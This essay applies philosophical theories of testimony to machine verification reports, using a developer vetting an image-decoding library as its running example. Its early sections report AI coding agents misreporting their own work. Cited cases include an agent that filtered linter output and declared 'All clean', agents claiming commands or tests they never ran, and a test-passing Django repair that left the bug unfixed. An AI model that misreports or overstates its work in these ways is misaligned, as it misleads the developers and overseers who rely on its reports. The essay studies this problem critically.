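# Machine Verification Reports and the Epistemology of Testimony

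## What does it mean to take a machine's word that something has been checked?

A machine verification report is an output in which a program or AI model, called the checker, states that it has checked an item and gives the outcome. The item may be a mathematical proof, a piece of software, a scientific result or another AI system. Programmers have worked with simple reports of this kind for decades. AI models have widened the range of things machines report on, and many of their reports are in ordinary sentences like those a colleague might write.

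The epistemology of testimony is the branch of philosophy concerned with when a person may believe something because someone else has stated it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) trace the subject's importance to the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 point that nobody has the time or mental capacity to master every field, so everybody depends on the word of scientists, journalists and other experts. Hardwig had human experts in mind, but a person who believes a program's report without repeating the check is in a similar position, except that there may be no human being who vouches for the particular claim.

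### One library, four reports

Suppose a developer wants to build a software library (ready-made code that other programs can call on) into her product to decode image files. The claim is that the library is free of memory errors, which happen when a program reads or writes a part of the computer's memory that it should leave alone. The program may then crash, and an attacker who can trigger the error with a doctored image may be able to take the program over. The developer has not studied the library's code, and the claim can reach her in four ways.

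| Source of the claim | The check | The record | The sentence she reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A proof checker | A program tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules | The proof, the exact statement it proves, and the program's verdict | "Proof accepted: no memory errors" |
| A test suite | The computer runs the library on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones | A log with the result of each test | "All tests pass" |
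| An AI checker | A trained model takes in the code and generates a judgement | The review itself, perhaps with a list of the files the model opened | "I found no memory errors. Approved." |
| An AI agent | Whatever commands the agent ran, if it ran any | A log of commands and their output | "I ran the checks and they passed" |

A check is an event on a computer at a certain time, and it leaves a record. The developer receives a sentence saying that the check was done, and often she looks at nothing else. People don't ordinarily distinguish between the check, the record and the sentence, which is usually harmless.

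A machine's report of a check can be unsupported even when the machine has invented nothing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own. The agent ran a linter, a program that scans code for faults, and filtered the output down to a line showing that the linter had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. It then told the user, "All clean." The linter had run and the line was accurate, but the same line can appear next to a list of faults, because applying no fixes only means leaving the files unchanged. A later run found a formatting error.

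### What the developer would have to believe

A formal proof is written in a language so strict that a program can check every step. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, illustrates the appeal of machine checking with Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 129 pages and took people months to verify. If the developer reads that a proof checker such as Lean has accepted a proof about her library, she has to believe that the checker applies its rules correctly, which has long been debated, and that the proof is about the thing she cares about. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. The specification is the formal statement of what the code should do, and the model is a mathematical description of the code and its surroundings.

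A real case shows how much this second belief can involve. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply to 239 entry points (places where an existing test program feeds data into a library), to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The proofs don't cover a developer who calls the library another way, compiles it for a different processor, or gives it a larger file. "Free of memory errors" is a fair headline for such a result, but she also needs to know the conditions. The record of a formal proof does contain what she needs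 to rerun the check on her own machine.

With the test suite, she has to believe that the tests ran on her version of the library, that they covered the parts that matter, and that a faulty library would have failed them. Programmers tend to take the last point for granted. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) points out that unit tests, which test small pieces of a program, confirm how the code behaves but do not prove that incorrect code would fail. Programmers can check this by breaking the code on purpose, for instance by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and seeing whether any test fails. In the image library, that sign might be in the comparison that stops the program from reading past the end of the file.

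*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines a repair that passed its official test without fixing the fault. In Django, a toolkit for building websites, a command that should have sent any waiting output immediately, which is called flushing, did nothing. An AI model changed the code so that every write also triggered a flush, but the command itself still did nothing. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote again, and then checked only whether a flush had happened at some point. The writes had triggered one, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the earlier flushes from the count and then gave the command, no flush followed. The repair also caused crashes on outputs that accept text but have no flush function, which had worked before.

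Tests written by the same agent that wrote the code can also share the code's errors. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 programs that agents had submitted as finished but that failed an independent evaluation. In 71 of them, the program and the calculations used to test it shared an unexamined assumption or mistake, so agreement between the two was weak evidence that the program was correct.

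An AI checker is a trained model that judges an item and states its verdict, usually in ordinary language. The check is a computation inside a neural network that people cannot follow from input to output. It leaves almost no record, and the main thing it leaves is the review that the developer reads. She has to believe that the model is good at spotting memory errors in code like this. How good such models are has to be measured, and the early signs are mixed at best. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that coding agents asked to review "barely tell right from wrong". If she also relies on the review's explanation, she has to believe that it matches whatever produced the verdict. Loi, who studied how AI models grade political arguments, warns in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) against assuming that a written evaluation matches the computation behind a score.

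When an agent says "I ran the checks and they passed", "the checks" might be a proof, a test suite or a second model's review, and the developer who accepts this takes on the beliefs that go with whichever it was. She also has to believe that a check took place, and it may not have happened. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the term "phantom invocation" for cases in which an agent claims to have run a command that does not appear in its log and makes up the result. In the experiments of *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build other agents, the logs contradicted six of the final reports on new builds. In four of those six, the agent claimed that code worked or had passed verification, although the code, or the part of it in question, had never run in its final form.

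Some cases fall between checked and unchecked. In 15 of the 249 failed programs in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, the agent tested its work, then changed it and submitted the new version without retesting it. Gao describes an agent whose edit to Django broke a function that the testing program needed to start. Neither of the two requested test suites reached its first test, so their outcomes were unknown, but the agent declared the bug fixed.

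Agents seem to exaggerate what their work achieved more often than they invent work they never did. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 work reports from real sessions (37.24%). They also sorted 339 claims that agents had conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. Only 13 misstated whether or when the agent had done something or what the action had changed, whereas 235 overstated what real work had achieved. The sessions came from developers of public projects who had agreed to have their logs collected, so the proportions may differ inside companies, and users can only object to what they notice. Still, the problem does not seem to be temporary. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,118 episodes in which developers pushed back against a coding agent. The agent had reported inaccurately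 on its own work in 22.58% of them, and that share grew over time even as the overall rate of pushback fell.

### Why she does not simply check for herself

A developer can check a small program herself instead of trusting a report, but with much current software she can't, or at least doesn't. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. 82% of respondents said that developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand before it goes into the codebase. But 58% said that they understand the intent of such code and not every detail, and another 11% said that they mostly make sure it runs and passes its tests, which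 means reading verification reports.

The reason is largely speed. Osmani (2026) notes in *Agentic Code Review*, an engineer's account of his own practice, that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) likewise report that human bottlenecks later in the process hold back much of the gain from faster coding.

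The mismatch is greater still with formal proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel, its central checking program, had checked it against an approved specification. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that total for the 123 libraries Claude worked on. Reading one line a second, day and night, a person would need 75 days for the Signal proofs and nearly six years for Claude's. However, the Signal proofs rest on only about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that people have to take on trust, which would take a little over seven hours to read at the same pace. Understanding formal definitions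 takes longer than that, but a team could work through 26,000 lines with care. People can therefore still check a proof's assumptions even when the proof itself is far too long for them to check.

Reports also continue to be used after they are first read. Yang and colleagues observe that a later developer or agent who takes over a task will usually read the earlier report rather than retrace the work behind it. A false claim that is missed once may therefore never be checked again.

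### What would give her the right to believe

Suppose the developer reads one of the four sentences and comes to believe that the library is free of memory errors. Philosophers use the word "warrant" for whatever gives a person the right to hold a belief. A warranted belief can still be false, as hers would be if she formed it properly but the library contained an obscure error.

Justification is warrant that consists in having reasons. The developer could give a reason for believing the report if she had planted forty memory errors in other libraries and seen the AI checker find thirty-nine of them. She could also give one if she had read the specification behind the formal proof and knew how the proof checker works.

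Entitlement is warrant that does not depend on having reasons, and it lasts until there is reason to doubt. Eyesight is the usual example. A person who sees a cup on the table may believe it is there without first gathering evidence that her eyes are reliable. Small children, who could not gather such evidence, seem entitled to the same belief. If something similar holds for the developer, she may read "Proof accepted", understand it and believe it without knowing anything in particular about the program that printed it. Whether people are ever entitled to believe a machine's output in this way is very much disputed.

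A defeater is a reason to think that the report is false or its source unreliable, and it removes the warrant, whichever kind it was. The library might crash on a holiday photograph with an error message that points to a misuse of memory, which is direct evidence against the report. Or the developer might learn that the agent often describes tests it never ran. The library may still be sound, but she can no longer believe it is on the agent's word. She could open the log and find the tests there, but her belief would then rest on the log. Her discovery about the agent would not undermine an accepted proof, provided that she got the proof checker's verdict from the checker itself and not from the agent. It is less clear whether general statistics are defeaters. Somebody who knows that more than a third of sampled work reports contained an unfaithful claim has learned something about agents,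 but it takes further argument to settle whether this gives her a reason to doubt the particular report she is reading.

### The two questions

One question is whether the developer needs independent reasons before she may believe a verification report. Reductionists about testimony require positive reasons for thinking a source reliable, and those reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists allow belief by default unless there is a defeater. The reductionist demand is hard to meet because, if she looks for evidence that an AI checker is reliable, she will mostly find more reports from people or machines: the maker's published figures, other people's accounts of their experience, and evaluations graded by another AI model.

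The other question is whether the report is testimony at all. Testimony is a statement offered as true, which a recipient may believe because it was stated, and philosophers disagree about what more it requires. Marchal and colleagues note that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or intentions to communicate the way people do. They set the dispute aside because the effects of these systems on people matter either way. The dispute is harder for the developer to set aside, because if a machine needs beliefs or intentions to testify, and has none, she may be doing something closer to reading a thermometer, forming a belief from the state of a device without being told anything.

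The developer's four reports may differ in whether they count as testimony. A test suite prints "All tests pass" when its count of failures is zero, and a green light could replace the words without any loss. "I ran the checks and they passed" has the grammatical form of a person giving her word about what she did. Whether a report counts as testimony also bears on the first question, because the default right that anti-reductionists defend is a right to believe testimony. If a machine's report is something else, that right does not automatically apply, and the developer needs either a separate argument for believing such reports by default or her own reasons for believing them.

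## When is a person justified in believing what someone tells them?

Philosophers developed the arguments for and against a default right to believe testimony with human speakers in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the dispute with a pair of cases like these. In the first, a football fan hears that her team won last night from a friend, a sports reporter who she knows rarely gets a result wrong. In the second, she hears the same news from a stranger. She doesn't know whether he usually tells the truth, but she has no reason to doubt him. Hardly anyone denies that she may believe her friend, but it is much less clear that she may believe the stranger.

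Reductionists hold that a hearer is warranted in believing what a speaker says if and only if she has no undefeated defeater and has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, where those reasons don't ultimately rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists require only that she have no undefeated defeater, though some add that she must stay alert for defeaters. Only undefeated defeaters count, because further evidence can defeat a defeater. If a friend tells a sports fan the result of a game, and someone warns her that the friend likes to invent results, she has a defeater. If she then learns that the warning was about someone else, that defeater is defeated.

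The right that anti-reductionists describe is an entitlement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* compares an entitlement to an adult citizen's right to vote, which she has whether or not she knows she has it. Many philosophers also call a belief held by entitlement "justified", so in the literature on testimony that word often covers any warranted belief.

Reductionists think that the right to believe testimony reduces to more basic sources: the hearer perceives that somebody has spoken, remembers how such statements have turned out, and infers that this one is probably true. On this view, the fact that somebody said something is not by itself a reason to believe or disbelieve it. Graham (2018), in *Social Knowledge and Social Norms*, points to an older dispute about the senses with the same structure. Some philosophers held that people must infer the existence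 of tables and trees from patterns in their sensations, while their opponents held that people may take what they see at face value. Anti-reductionists think that people may likewise believe testimony without support from more basic sources.

### Hume and Reid

Reductionists trace their view to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of Miracles* (1748, reprinted 1910), Hume held that people could hardly live without testimony, and that their trust in it comes from experience, like all beliefs about matters of fact. People learn that fire burns wood by seeing it happen, not by thought alone. Similarly, they trust reports because they have found that the facts usually agree with them. Hume wrote that experience has also taught people that memory is fairly tenacious, that people are commonly inclined to the truth, and that they feel shame when caught in a lie. Without these discoveries, he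 wrote, "we should never repose the least confidence in human testimony".

So trust should vary with the record. A hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other leave a person in doubt, whereas a hundred to one gives her a good deal of assurance. Hume also wanted hearers to notice when witnesses contradict one another, have something to gain, hesitate, or insist too violently. The more unusual the reported event, the better the testimony has to be. This standard can lead someone to reject true testimony, as one of Hume's own examples shows. An Indian prince who had never encountered frost refused to believe the first accounts of it, which were true, and Hume judged that he "reasoned justly".

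Thomas Reid published the classic statement of the opposite view in 1764. In a passage Graham quotes at length, Reid argued that God had planted two matching principles in human nature. The principle of veracity is a propensity to speak the truth. He thought even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, because people speak the truth naturally and need some temptation to lie. The principle of credulity is a disposition to believe what others say. It is unlimited in children until they encounter deceit, and it remains strong throughout life.

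Hume and Reid agreed that people are mostly inclined to tell the truth. Hume thought this fact supports a hearer's belief only once she has learned it from experience, while Reid thought she starts out trusting others and learns from experience when to withdraw that trust.

### Testimony in general, or this speaker now

A reductionist has to say what the positive reasons are reasons for. Global reductionists answer that the hearer needs reasons to think testimony reliable in general. If a friend says that he has got a puppy, she must be in a position to reason like this:

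1. My friend said that he got a puppy.
2. Most people tell the truth most of the time.
3. So my friend got a puppy.

C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book did much to revive the subject, argued that nobody could establish the premise about most people without already trusting testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a hearer who asks Bill whether Alice told the truth, then asks Carly whether Bill is trustworthy. If she checks Carly by going back to Alice or Bill, she argues in a circle. If she asks Donald instead, the same question arises about him.

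An obvious reply is that a hearer can check some statements herself, for example by looking out of the window when somebody says it is raining. Coady further objected that nobody has the time or the means to check testimony in general, which would require confirming a great many facts of history, medicine and biology. The facts that are easy to check are also a poor sample of the rest, since a speaker is unlikely to be wrong about the rain and has little to gain by lying about it. First-hand checks therefore support a modest claim about everyday reports, but give much less support to the sweeping premise that global reductionists need.

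Some reductionists try to draw more support from the evidence a hearer already has. Alvin Goldman and others use probability theory to show how that evidence might raise her confidence in a report. Others appeal to inference to the best explanation. They argue that if the most likely explanation for a speaker's statement is that the speaker knows it is true, then the statement is evidence for what it claims. Philosophers have not settled whether these replies work.

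Elizabeth Fricker, the leading defender of local reductionism, objects to global reductionism for a different reason. She argues that testimony is too varied for its general reliability to mean much. People are very good at reporting which music they like and much worse at reporting on politics, and an average over both is no guide to either. Hume already leaned toward this view, because he let assurance depend on how often a particular kind of report had matched a particular kind of fact.

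Local reductionists ask only for reasons to trust this speaker, on this matter, now:

1. My friend said that he got a puppy.
2. My friend usually tells the truth in situations like this one and about matters like pets.
3. So my friend got a puppy.

The hearer can support the premise about her friend without a chain of informants, because on earlier occasions when he announced a new pet, she went to his house and saw it. Fricker demands such support because lies and honest mistakes are common, and a message can go wrong at many points on its way. To avoid being duped, a hearer has to sort good testimony from bad, which means having grounds to think the speaker is sincere and competent on that occasion. Fricker regards anyone who believes without such grounds as gullible.

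### Small children and helpful strangers

Children are the standard counterexample to both forms of reductionism. A three-year-old believes her parents about many things she cannot observe, and most people think she is entitled to do so and learns a lot that way. Graham describes three ways she falls short of the reductionist's standard. She lacks some of the concepts needed to argue that her parents are reliable. She has not seen enough of the world to support the argument's premises. Even with the concepts and the evidence, she probably could not put them together and base her belief on the result.

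A reductionist can answer that small children are not warranted in believing what they hear, as James Van Cleve has done, or that developmental psychology has shown them to be better judges of informants than they seem. Graham rejects the first answer outright and thinks the psychological evidence does not establish the second. In 1995, Fricker gave a different answer. She grants children a default right to believe what they are told, but denies it to adults because they have a body of connected beliefs about people and the world and must use it to decide whom to trust.

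Graham thinks this amounts to conceding the argument. Much of what an adult knows about the world, including who is reliable, came from other people when she was too young to check it. If she may now use those beliefs as reasons, her reasons ultimately rest on testimony, and the reductionist condition loses its distinctive clause. Graham seems right about the structure of warrant, but Fricker keeps the practically important requirement that adults not ignore relevant background knowledge they have. Graham also accepts this requirement, and suspects that Fricker's real worry was always lazy believing.

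The example of children may also be a problem for some anti-reductionists. The philosopher Michael Williams argued, against a rival account of entitlement in perception and memory, that if doubts can cancel a person's right to believe something, that person must be able to answer proper challenges to it. Small children often could not. If the same holds for testimony, a child's right to believe her father might last only until an older brother contradicts him.

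The other common counterexample involves an adult traveller who arrives in a country she has never visited, asks a stranger on the street for directions to her hotel, and hears that it is three blocks down the road. She seems entitled to believe the answer. Yet she knows next to nothing about the stranger and very little about how honestly people in the area answer such questions, so local reductionism apparently implies that she should withhold belief. Tim Kenyon replies that even a hearer who knows little about the speaker can draw on the context. Presumably the traveller can see, for example, that the stranger has nothing to gain by misleading her and that he answered without hesitating.

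Kenyon's reply has some force, because few real encounters offer as few clues as the philosopher's example. But such clues help the traveller only if she also assumes that people with nothing to gain usually give honest directions here, as they do at home. The more she relies on this generalisation about human beings, the closer she comes to the global premise that local reductionists hoped to avoid.

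### A blogger and some aliens

Reductionists have counterexamples of their own. Suppose someone picks a website at random and reads a claim by an anonymous blogger. She has no evidence against the claim or its author. If the absence of defeaters is enough to justify belief, she may believe the claim, but Fricker considers this plainly irresponsible.

Anti-reductionists have several replies. Graham stresses that a default right to believe doesn't permit people to ignore counterevidence, and that it leaves room for filters and vigilance. He adds that reductionists usually argue for the dangers of gullibility without empirical evidence, and cites empirical work suggesting that a trusting disposition may be a fairly good way to reach the truth. The point about counterevidence partly answers the blogger example, since most adults know that anonymous websites carry a lot of rubbish, and an anti-reductionist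 can count that knowledge as a defeater.

Jennifer Lackey designed a case that counters this argument. A person sees a group of aliens drop a notebook. The writing looks like English and appears to say that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no defeater, since she knows nothing about the aliens that would make the statement doubtful. She also has no evidence in its favour. She can't tell whether aliens value the truth, write fiction, or use words to mean what she does. Filtering doesn't help her because she doesn't know what to filter for. Believing the notebook seems irrational to most readers, and if they are right, the absence of defeaters is not enough to justify belief.

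An anti-reductionist might answer that total ignorance of a source is itself a defeater. This answer handles the notebook case but concedes a lot to the reductionist. If a hearer must know something about the kind of source she is dealing with before the default applies, she needs positive information after all.

### Lackey's mixed view

Reductionists seem to ask too much of the hearer in the traveller example, and anti-reductionists too little in the notebook example. Lackey concludes that both sides make the same mistake of considering only the hearer. On her view, whether a testimonial belief is warranted depends on both the speaker and the hearer. The speaker must in fact be a reliable reporter, whether or not the hearer can show it. The hearer must have some positive reasons that do not come from testimony, but because the warrant also depends on the speaker's reliability, these reasons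 can be far weaker than a reductionist would accept. They only have to be good enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational. As before, there must also be no undefeated defeater.

Her view handles the main cases well. The traveller has weak reasons of the kind Kenyon describes, so she is justified in believing the man on the corner if he knows the area and answers honestly. The person with the notebook has no reasons at all, and so is not justified in believing what it says, however truthful the aliens are. Lackey hopes her view also covers children, who might have weak reasons to trust their parents long before they could have strong ones.

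Lackey's view still faces two difficulties. The standard for hearers has to be low enough for a three-year-old to meet but high enough to exclude the notebook, and it is hard to say in general terms where it lies. And because warrant also depends on the speaker, a hearer can do everything right and still lack it. Suppose two travellers ask for directions on the same corner, with the same clues to go on. One asks a reliable local. The other asks a man who is just as fluent and friendly but gets streets wrong half the time, although he gets this one right. On Lackey's view only the first traveller is warranted, and neither could tell which of them she is. Philosophers who think that warrant should depend on what is available to the believer will find this unacceptable, while those who already think that warrant requires a reliable source will not be troubled.

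### What could make trust the default

Even someone who accepts a default right to believe may wonder why there should be one. Paul Faulkner raises this question by comparing a conversation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would do best by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Graham (2012) explains in *Testimony, Trust, and Social Norms* that the receiver wants the truth, while the sender wants to have an influence. If these were their only motives, trusting by default would be foolish. Anti-reductionists therefore usually assume that testimony is reliable in normal conditions, and they need to explain why.

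Reid's explanation relied on the two natural dispositions, which he attributed to God. His modern followers mostly keep the psychology but attribute it to evolution and culture. Graham mentions research showing that young children volunteer information to adults who seem to need it, which fits the idea that humans are born helpful.

In 1993, the philosopher Tyler Burge offered a more ambitious explanation, which supports what he calls the Acceptance Principle. It holds that a person is entitled to accept anything that somebody presents as true and that she can understand, unless she has stronger reasons not to. *What Entitlement Is* (Majors 2015) quotes the principle in full. On Burge's view, the hearer doesn't infer that a statement is true from the fact that someone made it. Albert Casullo objected that understanding a statement gives the hearer something that looks like a reason, which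 would turn the supposed entitlement into a justification. Majors replies that understanding can help warrant a belief without being a premise from which the hearer argues.

Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs Burge's argument for the principle in three steps:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth.
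3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.

A "sign" here is an indication that holds unless something counts against it. Burge supports the link between intelligibility and rationality by pointing out that a being can express a definite thought only if it has beliefs and intentions and uses reasons in forming them. He supports the link between rationality and truth by arguing that such a being has capacities, like perception and memory, that normally give it true beliefs, and that it would not make assertions about matters beyond its competence. Burge thinks we can establish both links by reflecting on the nature of reason, without surveying how often people tell the truth.

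A rational person may have excellent reasons to lie, so a speaker's rationality seems to give hearers no reason to think she is honest. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests. A liar may be serving her own ends sensibly, but she sets one function of her reason against another and so is not fully rational. Hearers may presume that a speaker is not in this conflict unless they have a special reason for suspicion.

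Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts this defence of it. He argues that having a function does not guarantee performing it reliably. A rabbit's danger-detection system, for example, may raise mostly false alarms and still keep the rabbit alive. Much testimony also passes on what the speaker saw or heard, and Burge later gave up the claim that reflection alone can show perception to be reliable. Finally, reason might have the function of supporting truth regardless of personal interest without also having the function of passing truth on to other people. The rabbit objection seems the most damaging, because it would apply even if Burge were right about what reason is for.

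Burge has also retreated from his related 1993 claim that a hearer could sometimes get warrant from testimony without any support from the senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that he came to see this as a large mistake, because a hearer must first perceive the words. Graham (2018) notes in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* that Burge kept the view that the reliability of communication has its basis in reason.

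Graham's own explanation relies partly on social norms. Following the social scientist Cristina Bicchieri, he defines a social norm as a pattern of behaviour that a group approves of and enforces through informal rewards and penalties. Telling the truth is a norm in this sense, but wearing a coat in winter isn't, since people would wear one whatever their neighbours thought. People believe that others expect them to be honest, and they fear ridicule, a bad reputation or exclusion if they aren't. Many also come to value honesty for itself. This pressure changes the prisoner's dilemma that Faulkner describes, because a speaker who misleads now has something to lose. Graham's evidence that truth-telling is a norm is mostly that social scientists regularly list it as one. This is good evidence that the norm exists, but it doesn't show how well people follow it.

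Hume had already counted shame among the reasons to trust testimony, but he thought hearers must have learned from experience that liars feel it. Graham holds that the pressure on speakers to tell the truth can make a hearer's trust reliable even if she has never thought about that pressure.

### Which of these grounds are about human beings

Reid's ground is a claim about human psychology, whether God or evolution is responsible for the dispositions, while Graham's is about human social life. Norms of honesty work on speakers who care what others think of them and whom others can reward or punish, and Graham gives no reason to expect truth from a speaker outside such a community. Neither ground supports believing the aliens' notebook.

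Burge, by contrast, mentions no human trait of the speaker in his argument. Graham remarks that it would also apply to a Martian or "an intelligent blob", provided that the source is rational. Burge thus seems committed to a default right to believe the notebook, if it really is in English, and would need a stronger reason against believing it to override that right. Facts about humans do matter on the hearer's side, because Burge holds that an entitlement depends on a capacity that is reliable in normal conditions. He says little about what those conditions are, but Graham takes them to be the ones in which the capacity developed. For the capacity to understand speech, that means the evolution of human language and the childhood in which each hearer learned to talk, surrounded by other people.

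## Can a machine's output count as testimony?

Elizabeth Fricker, the local reductionist, calls the automatic voice that reads out train times at a station "fake testimony", because it sounds like somebody making a statement when nobody is. She also thinks that a traveller who learns that a machine is announcing airport departures may go on believing what she hears. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) treats her position as an example of the common view that only persons can testify, however much people learn from machines. Philosophers who hold this view name several things that a testifier must have and a machine supposedly lacks.

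### What philosophers expect of a testifier

Many definitions of testimony require an intention. In the standard case, one person believes something and intends to pass that belief on to another. A machine without beliefs or intentions can't do this, so under these definitions its output is not testimony, even if it is always right.

But people sometimes learn from words whose author never meant to inform them. Readers learn about Sylvia Plath's life from her diaries, which were published after her death, and an eavesdropper can learn from a conversation between strangers. Jennifer Lackey allows for such cases. On her account, an act of communication can be testimony either because the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information or because other people can reasonably take it to convey that information. The second condition seems to include machine output, since a developer can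 reasonably take "All tests pass" to convey that the tests passed. Lackey excludes machines by adding that testimony comes from persons, who have intentions, desires and goals. Her examples are consistent with this requirement, because Plath and the strangers had intentions when they wrote or spoke, though not the intention to inform the people who learned from them.

Another requirement is that a testifier could have been insincere. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a machine that gathers information, draws inferences and prints statements. What it prints depends directly on its internal state, and if the two don't match, the machine has broken down. Williams thought such a machine makes assertions only in an impoverished sense, because a person who asserts something decides whether to say what she believes.

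Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, replies that a machine can be insincere by design. Suppose a coffee retailer paid engineers to make a car's navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers would pass its shops. The system would give false directions while working as intended. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, describe a real case they heard about from an engineer. When a call centre announces a caller's place in the queue, the number may be one the designers chose to stop callers from hanging up. In both examples, though, the designers are doing the deceiving, so the examples support the idea that people speak through machines at least as well as they support the idea that machines speak.

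Language models fit Williams's description less neatly. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, discusses an experiment in which Berg and colleagues suppressed the features associated with deception and role-play inside a language model. The model then almost always affirmed that it had experiences. When the researchers amplified the same features, the usual denials came back. So the route from such a model's internal states to its output is less direct than the one Williams described. It doesn't follow that the model believes one thing and decides to say another. Šekrst suspects the model was drawing on the way humans describe themselves in the training text.

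A third group of philosophers, including Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, hold the assurance view. Muddy boots in the hall are evidence that a man has been gardening, whether or not he wants his wife to think so. If he tells her that he has been gardening, he also guarantees that it is true, and she may complain to him if it isn't. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) describes the view as holding that this assurance justifies the hearer's belief without being evidence. A machine that can't take responsibility for anything can't give this assurance.

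Freiman and Miller object that human speakers don't always give a guarantee either. In their example, Constable Azoulay wonders how his wife Betty is. His question reaches her through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour, and the answer "She's fine" comes back the same way. Each go-between is responsible for passing the message on accurately, but not for Betty's health. If the constable complains that she was ill that morning, the paperboy can fairly reply that he is only repeating what he heard. The example shows that a person can deliver testimony without guaranteeing its content. However, a defender of the assurance view can say that Betty gave the guarantee and the others passed it on. When a program reports the result of a new check, no one is in Betty's position to give that guarantee.

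The last requirement is that people must be able to trust a testifier, and most philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. A doctor who misses a common disease has let the patient down, whereas a driver whose speedometer fails may be annoyed but has not been betrayed. In Paul Faulkner's theory, a hearer who trusts a speaker expects her dependence on him to be part of his reason for being honest, and a speedometer cannot have such a reason. Álvarez and Espinosa conclude that testimony makes sense only within the norms of human social life. This seems right about testimony between friends or colleagues but too strict as a general requirement. A court can learn from a hostile witness whose admission damages his own case, even though nobody there expects him to care that the court depends on him.

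### Asserting as an action

The assurance view is a theory of why testimony justifies belief. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, make answerability a condition for saying anything at all:

1. To assert something is to perform an action for which the speaker is responsible.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.

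They rely on the American philosopher Robert Brandom for the first premise. On his account, a person who asserts that an object is made entirely of copper commits herself to further claims, such as that it conducts electricity, and gives up others, such as that it is made of aluminium. She also takes on a duty to defend the claim if challenged. Her commitments extend to her actions as well. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks confidently into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child has no idea that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run, and so cannot really mean the words.

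Sparrow and Flenady report that nearly everybody who writes about the ethics of AI accepts the second premise, that machines aren't responsible, though for different reasons. Their own reason is that responsibility makes sense only for a being that could feel remorse or suffer punishment. People tell remorse from irritation by a person's face, voice and body, and they would have no such evidence from something that looks like a filing cabinet. They concede that this explanation is controversial, but their argument requires only that machines aren't responsible, whatever the reason.

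They compare a reliable machine to another of Brandom's examples, a parrot that a trainer has taught to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. Someone who knows about the training can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot has not made a claim that it could defend or that commits it to anything else.

If this is correct, people's success in using machines needs explaining. Sparrow and Flenady's explanation is that a human being has almost always vouched for the machine already. A designer, manufacturer or regulator accepts responsibility for the accuracy of its outputs, and other people may then use those outputs as reasons. The person who vouches need not be able to explain how the machine works. It can be enough that he has observed it to be reliable over time and that his peers respect his judgement. But he remains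 responsible, and if an output is wrong, "the machine said so" is at best an excuse. The community can also decide later that he should never have vouched for the machine.

Suppose the developer with the image library gets her review from a free AI checker. Its makers disclaim all responsibility for its output, and nobody else has tested it. Sparrow and Flenady hold that without a person to vouch for a machine, its outputs are "evidentially worthless". On their view, the developer would have no reason to believe the review, even if the tool were the best in the world. She could watch the tool over many reviews and vouch for it herself, but then she would be answerable for her own belief. Her company could not solve the problem by ordering a junior engineer to sign reviews he has no means of checking. That would hold him responsible for claims he never made, which Sparrow and Flenady think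 is probably unjust.

Their own parrot example does not support calling an unendorsed report "worthless." The parrot's squawk is good evidence that something red is nearby even if no one has vouched for the bird, although a listener has to know that the squawk correlates with red things before she can use it. An unendorsed report from a reliable checker is evidence in the same way, even though no one has taken responsibility for defending it.

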